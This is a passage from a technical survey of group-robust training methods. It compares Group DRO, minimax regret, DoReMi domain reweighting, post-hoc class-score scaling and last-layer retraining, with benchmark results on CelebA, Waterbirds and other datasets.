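They first tested the method on synthetic data with up to 50 groups of 100 points. Half the groups followed the curve x² with a noise variance between 1 and 2, and the other half followed x² + 1 with almost no noise. Group DRO's fit moved towards the lower curve, because even a model on that curve has a higher loss on the noisiest groups than on the quiet ones. Minimax regret and the moment-based method both settled about halfway between the curves. Minimax regret's running time rose steeply with the number of groups, while the moment-based method's stayed close to Group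 DRO's.

The second test used CelebA. In the noisy version, coin flips replaced the labels of half the dark-haired people, so about a quarter of the labels in those two groups were wrong. The table shows how many percentage points each group's accuracy fell below the best achievable for that group.

| Data | Method | Dark-haired women | Dark-haired men | Blond women | Blond men | Average accuracy |
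|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Group DRO | 8.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 92.4% |
| Clean | Minimax regret | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 92.5% |
| Clean | Moment-based | 7.4 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 89.3% |
| Noisy | Group DRO | 3.6 | 2.8 | 14.6 | 28.9 | 73.2% |
| Noisy | Minimax regret | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 73.9% |
| Noisy | Moment-based | 4.7 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 71.3% |

On clean data, minimax regret and Group DRO perform almost identically, as expected when everyone in a group has the same label. The moment-based method does worse than both, with a highest regret of 15.3 points, for blond women, although the paper's summary column gives 13.3.

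On noisy data, the result resembles the opening example. Group DRO and minimax regret both have a highest raw error of about 29%, calculated by adding the unavoidable 25% to the shortfalls of the dark-haired groups. Group DRO does about one point better on dark-haired men, but 8 points worse on blond women and 19 points worse on blond men. Its average accuracy is also slightly lower, so most of its losses on the blond groups brought no gain elsewhere.

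On noisy data, the moment-based method matches the highest regret of minimax regret, but its average accuracy is 2.6 points lower. It is also faster. On clean CelebA it took about seven and a half hours, while minimax regret took twelve and a half, more than half of which was spent training the four benchmark models. Group DRO took just under five hours. With only four groups, saving five hours of computing doesn't seem worth the loss of accuracy, but it could be with hundreds of groups.

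### Choosing training text for language models

Excess loss also guides the choice of training data for language models. Training text comes from domains such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers, some of which are inherently less predictable. An adversary that compared raw losses would put its weight on the least predictable text, even if the model could learn nothing more from it.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, compare the model with a reference model instead. Their method has three steps:

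1. Train a small reference model on some initial mixture of the domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO on its excess loss over the reference. At each step, multiply each domain's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole of step 2, discard the proxy, and train a large model in the ordinary way on data sampled in those proportions.

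They tested it on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, using two small models with 280 million parameters each and a large one with 8 billion. The share of general web pages in the training mixture rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of papers from PubMed Central, a medical archive, fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture, and it reached the default's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the small models added 8% to the computation.

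The large model's loss fell in all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their share of the training data, so the default mixture was inside the Pareto frontier. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, which leaves room for more text of intermediate difficulty that helps it on everything else.

DoReMi measures excess loss against a reference model trained on a mixture of domains. That model may be far from the best achievable on any one domain, so excess loss is not true regret. If a domain has a tiny share of the initial mixture, the reference model will do badly on it and the benchmark will be lenient. Running the method again with the new weights as the initial mixture can help. On a second dataset, the weights from the first round did about as well as equal weights, and those from the second did about as well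 as weights tuned on the test tasks.

DoReMi also replaces negative excess losses on individual tokens (pieces of words) with zero, which reintroduces some noise. If the proxy model's loss is 1 higher than the reference model's on one token and 1 lower on another, the average excess is zero, but DoReMi computes it as 0.5.

The resulting weights are not very stable. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, most of the extra weight went to a different collection of web pages. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that the weights fluctuate widely during training and depend on the quality of the reference model. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) attributes the oscillation to using each text only once in training, so that every update relies on a new, noisy measurement of each domain's loss. *DomainPilot* (2026) objects that the loss on a text combines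 the effects of novelty, noise, the difficulty of the domain and the instability of short texts. A reference model only partly separates these effects. *DomainPilot* also says the method takes three times as much computation in total as ordinary training, which would be true if the reference and proxy were as large as the final model.

DoReMi also improved on default proportions in a later comparison. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6 billion and 30 billion tokens of a different text collection. With both amounts of text, DoReMi improved prediction of the text and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. ODM, which adjusts the mixture during the main training run and needs no reference model, also improved both measures, so the improvement is not unique to minimax weighting.

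Step 3 may lose some of the benefit, because the weights multiply the losses during proxy training but become sampling proportions for the large model. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) compares loss weighting with sampling in a linear regression problem with two domains. Giving each domain its own learning rate, which has the same effect as weighting its loss, reached a pair of losses where no change of mixture with a shared learning rate could lower either loss further without raising the other. In one example with equal proportions, separate learning rates lowered the loss on both domains.

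In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to steady the weights by penalizing moves away from equality and using an update that extrapolates from recent changes. They continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model and compared their rule with an existing DoReMi-like rule that adjusts domain weights during training. After 92 million tokens, average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.9% with their rule and 48.9% with the existing one. About two thirds of that difference came from a single reading task, on which accuracy rose by 7 points. Cao and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. We also cannot tell from an average over tasks whether the new weights helped the domain where the model was furthest behind.

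## Can the balance be set after training?

The methods described so far fix the balance between groups during training, so a developer who wants a different balance has to retrain the classifier. But part of the balance depends only on the decision threshold, which the developer can change in seconds.

In the example with two Gaussian classes, ordinary training puts the cut at 1.10. Moving it to 0.5 gives an average error of 9.1% and an error of 31% on the rare class. That is between the ordinary rule (7.0% and 53.9%) and the minimax rule (15.9% for both). If the classifier outputs probabilities, the developer can multiply the rare class's probability by a factor s before picking the larger one, which puts the cut at

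x = (ln 9 − ln s)/2

A factor of 3.3 puts the threshold at 0.5, and a factor of 9 gives exactly the minimax rule. In this example, shifting the threshold achieves everything minimax training would, because there is only one feature and ERM already uses it correctly. In a neural network, robust training might also change the weight on each feature or which features the network computes.

### Scaling the class scores

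Seo and Han tested what a threshold shift alone can achieve. They took a trained network and tried 401 constants for each class, one class at a time, on a validation set with group labels. They kept the constants that scored best on whichever measure they were targeting.

On CelebA, this raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%, compared with 88.4% for Group DRO. A second version sorts the validation images into 20 clusters by their features and chooses separate constants for each cluster. Each new image gets the constants of its cluster. This version reached 87.2%.

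Their main results also give both scaled classifiers an average accuracy of 95.8%, which would make them better than Group DRO on average and nearly as good on the worst group. But those averages come from constants chosen to maximise average accuracy, and with these constants worst-group accuracy is only 45.0% with one set of constants and 44.1% with clusters. The next table gives both accuracies at a single setting, with the constants chosen for the worst group. (The supplementary results put the first scaled classifier at 82.1% instead of 82.8%.)

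| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 95.5% | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| ERM, scaled by class | 82.1% | 92.2% | 81.6% | 97.2% |
| ERM, scaled by class and cluster | 87.2% | 91.5% | 89.3% | 94.1% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 87.8% | 91.9% | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 93.2% | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| Group DRO, scaled by class | 89.7% | 93.7% | 89.1% | 96.4% |

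On CelebA, scaling by class achieves 88% of Group DRO's gain on the worst group but loses 3.3 points of average accuracy, one point more than Group DRO loses. When both classifiers are scaled, Group DRO is 7.6 points more accurate on the worst group and 1.5 points more accurate on average. A threshold shift therefore provides most, but not all, of Group DRO's gain on CelebA.

Training with equal class weights is easier to replace with scaling after training. It scored 70.6% on the worst group and 94.2% on average, and Seo and Han found that scaling the ordinary ERM network can reach the same scores.

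### Where one threshold is not enough

Scaling by class raised worst-group accuracy by only 5.3 points on Waterbirds, much less than on CelebA. This is probably because Waterbirds has a neglected minority in each class, while CelebA's neglected minority is all in the blond class.

Suppose a network scores each picture by adding 1 for a waterbird's shape or subtracting 1 for a landbird's, then adding 1.5 for a water background or subtracting 1.5 for land. It labels a picture as a waterbird if the score is above a threshold. A waterbird on land scores −0.5 and a landbird on water scores +0.5, so a threshold of 0 misclassifies both. Lowering the threshold below −0.5 corrects only the waterbird, and raising it above 0.5 corrects only the landbird. No threshold can correct both, because the landbird has the higher score.

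Two cuts, one for each background, can separate waterbirds from landbirds. On land backgrounds, waterbirds score −0.5 and landbirds −2.5, so a cut at −1.5 separates them. On water backgrounds, a cut at +1.5 does the same. Clusters that roughly follow the background would allow separate cuts, which may be why the second version reached 89.3% on Waterbirds. That version was slightly better than Group DRO on the worst group and 1.7 points worse on average.

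Seo and Han also replaced the clusters with a small network that predicts the misleading attribute. On CelebA, with group labels for 0.1% of the training portraits (about 160), the network predicted gender correctly 92.6% of the time. Using separate constants for each predicted gender then gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.4%, the same as Group DRO.

On CivilComments, scaling by class raised worst-group accuracy from 54.5% to 65.5%, and scaling by cluster raised it to 67.0%. Group DRO reached 67.7%. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, the gains were only 1.2 and 1.7 points. Its groups are regions that each contain many kinds of land use, so favouring one kind does little for any particular region. Group DRO did slightly worse than ERM on FMoW.

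Separate thresholds also help when a classifier may return more than one label. In conformal prediction, the classifier returns every label that passes a threshold, which the developer sets so that, say, 90% of the sets contain the right label. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, report a Waterbirds classifier whose sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. They compared several training methods on two datasets with four pretrained networks. The worst group's share of sets containing the right label differed between training methods by up to 35.8 points with one shared threshold, and by at most 2.4 with a threshold for each group.

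Including the true label in a prediction set is a weaker achievement than accuracy. With two classes, a set that contains both labels is always correct but gives the user no information. Robust training still had some value in these experiments, because it tended to give the worst group smaller sets once each group had its own threshold.

### Retraining only the last layer

The next option is to change how much each feature counts. The last layer of a typical network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the class scores. In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2021), Menon, Rawat and Kumar proposed retraining this layer or moving the threshold to reduce error on the worst subgroup.

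Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have already learned the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. An ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds reached 94% on the grey images, up from 38.4% on the originals. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on their predictions.

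Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. From the validation data, take every example of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

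Each balanced sample has about 530 images on Waterbirds and 730 on CelebA, fewer than the network's 2,048 features, so the penalty matters. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
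| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

DFR matches Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it is three points lower. It loses more average accuracy than Group DRO on CelebA and CivilComments.

DFR also has a data advantage because it trains on validation examples that Group DRO uses only to choose settings. On Waterbirds, the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Jo and colleagues list results for a version of DFR that takes its balanced sample from the training data instead. It still does very well on Waterbirds, with 90.2% accuracy on the worst group and 97.0% on average. On CelebA it gets 80.7% and 90.6%, worse than Group DRO on both measures. On CivilComments its worst-group accuracy is 58.0%, about the same as ERM's. One possible reason is that the network has already fitted the training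 examples, so their features look more reliable than those of new examples.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer gave a significant gain only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did harm when it was worse balanced. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both sets, keeping the amount of data constant. Some earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, but those gains came from balancing that researchers had introduced in other ways. For Waterbirds, for example, they had used half of the official validation set, which has many more birds on unusual backgrounds.

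Retraining only the last layer can correct poor worst-group accuracy caused by balancing the classes throughout training. On CelebA, giving the smaller class more weight throughout ERM training led to very poor worst-group accuracy, but class-balanced retraining of that network's last layer raised it to the level of the best class-balanced ERM network. Hill and colleagues attribute this recovery to the greater stability of fitting a linear layer to fixed features.

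### Correcting the last layer in a few directions

DFR replaces the whole last layer, which can also disturb predictions that were already right. The 2026 method from Gourabathina and colleagues, called MARLA, instead keeps the ERM network's scores and adds a small correction to them. It sets aside a fifth of the training data and gives each of these examples a weight proportional to

exp(γ(1 − pᵢ))

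where pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to the recorded label and γ controls how uneven the weights are. It then finds the k directions in which the features of the weighted examples vary most. With e(x) for the features of input x, and V for the matrix whose columns are those directions, the new scores are

new scores = old scores + AᵀVᵀe(x)

Training adjusts only A, which has k entries for each class and starts at zero. With ten directions and two classes, A has 20 entries, compared with 4,096 weights in the last layer of a ResNet-50.

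On CelebA, MARLA reached 85.0% accuracy on the worst group and 95.2% on average, while ERM in the same comparison reached 57.6% and 95.0%. This is roughly the change we would expect if the correction fixed mistakes on blond men, who make up under 1% of the portraits, and didn't change predictions for anyone else.

DFR's worst-group accuracy is higher, at 88.3%, but its average accuracy is 3.9 points lower. If blond men are the worst group for both methods, DFR classifies about three more of them correctly in every 10,000 portraits and makes about 390 more mistakes overall. The two results come from different studies, but differences in set-up alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

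Restricting the correction to a few directions seems to matter. When Gourabathina and colleagues allowed it to change the whole last layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

MARLA doesn't always avoid the trade-off. On CheXpert it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.2% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%. On MultiNLI its worst-group accuracy was 69.6%, about the same as ERM's 69.5% and well below the 77.7% that Group DRO reached in other work.

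### Compared with discarding data

The simplest alternative is to subsample the data so the groups are equal in size, then train as usual. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling or reweighting matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and added no settings to tune.

On CelebA, subsampling keeps only 5,548 of 162,770 portraits, yet it does about as well as cluster scaling or DFR on both measures. On Waterbirds it leaves only 224 images, which explains its low average accuracy. DFR avoids this problem because it learns its features from all 4,795 training images and uses a small balanced sample only to train the last layer. Subsampling also did worse than DFR on MultiNLI, where Kirichenko and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 68.9% and 74.7%, respectively.

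Equalising the classes instead of the groups needs no group labels, but it is unreliable. In Seo and Han's runs, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 65.7%, with an average accuracy of 94.5%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.8% and average accuracy was 93.8%, both lower than ERM's.

### Small validation groups

Scaling and DFR need few group labels, but those labels have to cover enough minority examples. Seo and Han repeated their CelebA experiment with smaller subsets of the validation set.

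| Share of validation set | Blond men, approximate number | Scaled by class, worst group | Scaled by class and cluster, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 182 | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| 50% | 91 | 83.3% | 86.9% |
| 10% | 18 | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 2 | 79.2% | 60.4% |

Scaling by class requires choosing only one ratio on a two-class problem, so two examples of blond men were nearly enough on average. However, the standard deviation between runs rose to 10 points. The cluster version has 20 ratios and lost 28 points. More flexible adjustments can correct more kinds of error, but they overfit sooner. The datasets that Delzer and Bender used have two validation images in each minority group, so a balanced sample for DFR would contain eight images.

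MARLA can work without group labels. When Gourabathina and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on the worst class, its accuracy on CelebA was still 82.8% for the worst group and 95.2% on average. This selection rule suits CelebA because the neglected group is in the rarer class. When they labelled only one identity in the CivilComments validation data and tested on all identities, MARLA's worst-group accuracy was between 65.2% and 66.8%, compared with 72.9% with every identity labelled.

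### Features the network never learned

No adjustment to the last layer can use information that the earlier layers have discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed something harder to recognise. In some versions the digit also matched the label in every training image, so the network could ignore the bottom half.

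Networks trained on those versions had 0% accuracy on the worst group. When the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer still recovered high accuracy, so the network had learned the harder feature without using it. When the bottom half showed a car or a truck, the network had failed to learn much of the information needed to tell them apart. If the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover accuracy on the vehicles too.

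The results on coloured digits are more worrying. In CMNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, colour is the misleading clue, and a quarter of the labels are wrong by design. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, Group DRO reached 73.1% on the worst group. DFR with training data reached 59.8%, MARLA 56.0% and AFR, which also retrains the last layer, 53.5%. Wrong labels can explain part of MARLA's and AFR's poor results, since both put more weight on examples the first network got wrong. They are a less obvious explanation for DFR, which doesn't select examples by their loss. ERM may have learned too little about the digits' shapes.

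### Did robust training improve the representation?

A robust objective can raise worst-group accuracy without teaching the network better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by using DFR to retrain the last layers of both robust and ordinary networks, then comparing them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO before retraining, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method's features beat ERM's by more than one or two points.

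They also found that DFR could not improve the best Group DRO networks, whose last layers were already close to optimal. Group DRO's gain on these datasets therefore came mostly from weighting existing features better. In a similar comparison on Waterbirds, *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) reports that a retrained classifier reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy with ERM features and 88.6% with Group DRO features.

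The same test changes the explanation of why Group DRO needs strong regularisation. On CelebA, ERM networks trained without a penalty on their parameters had the lowest worst-group accuracy before Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer and the highest afterwards. The penalty had apparently made the last layer rely less on gender without improving the features.

Waterbirds is a poor dataset for settling the question, however, because features learned from general photographs already work well on it and leave a robust objective little room for improvement. A ResNet-50 whose features came only from such photographs reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group with a new last layer. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before replacing the last layer raised this only to 92.9%.

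Some evidence also suggests that robust training does change the features. When Octadion and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network with Group DRO and then fitted a new last layer by ordinary ERM, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 51.6% to 73.8%. The new last layer was trained without any protection for minority groups, so the improvement must have come from the earlier layers.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different measurements. Izmailov and colleagues measured whether a last layer trained on balanced data can identify the bird from the network's features, and it can do so equally well with either network. An ordinary last layer, trained on unbalanced data, uses whichever features are easiest to exploit. Group DRO may make the bird more prominent relative to the background without adding any information about it. That change helps little if a developer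 has a balanced sample for training the last layer, but it could add 22 points if the developer has no group labels for that step.
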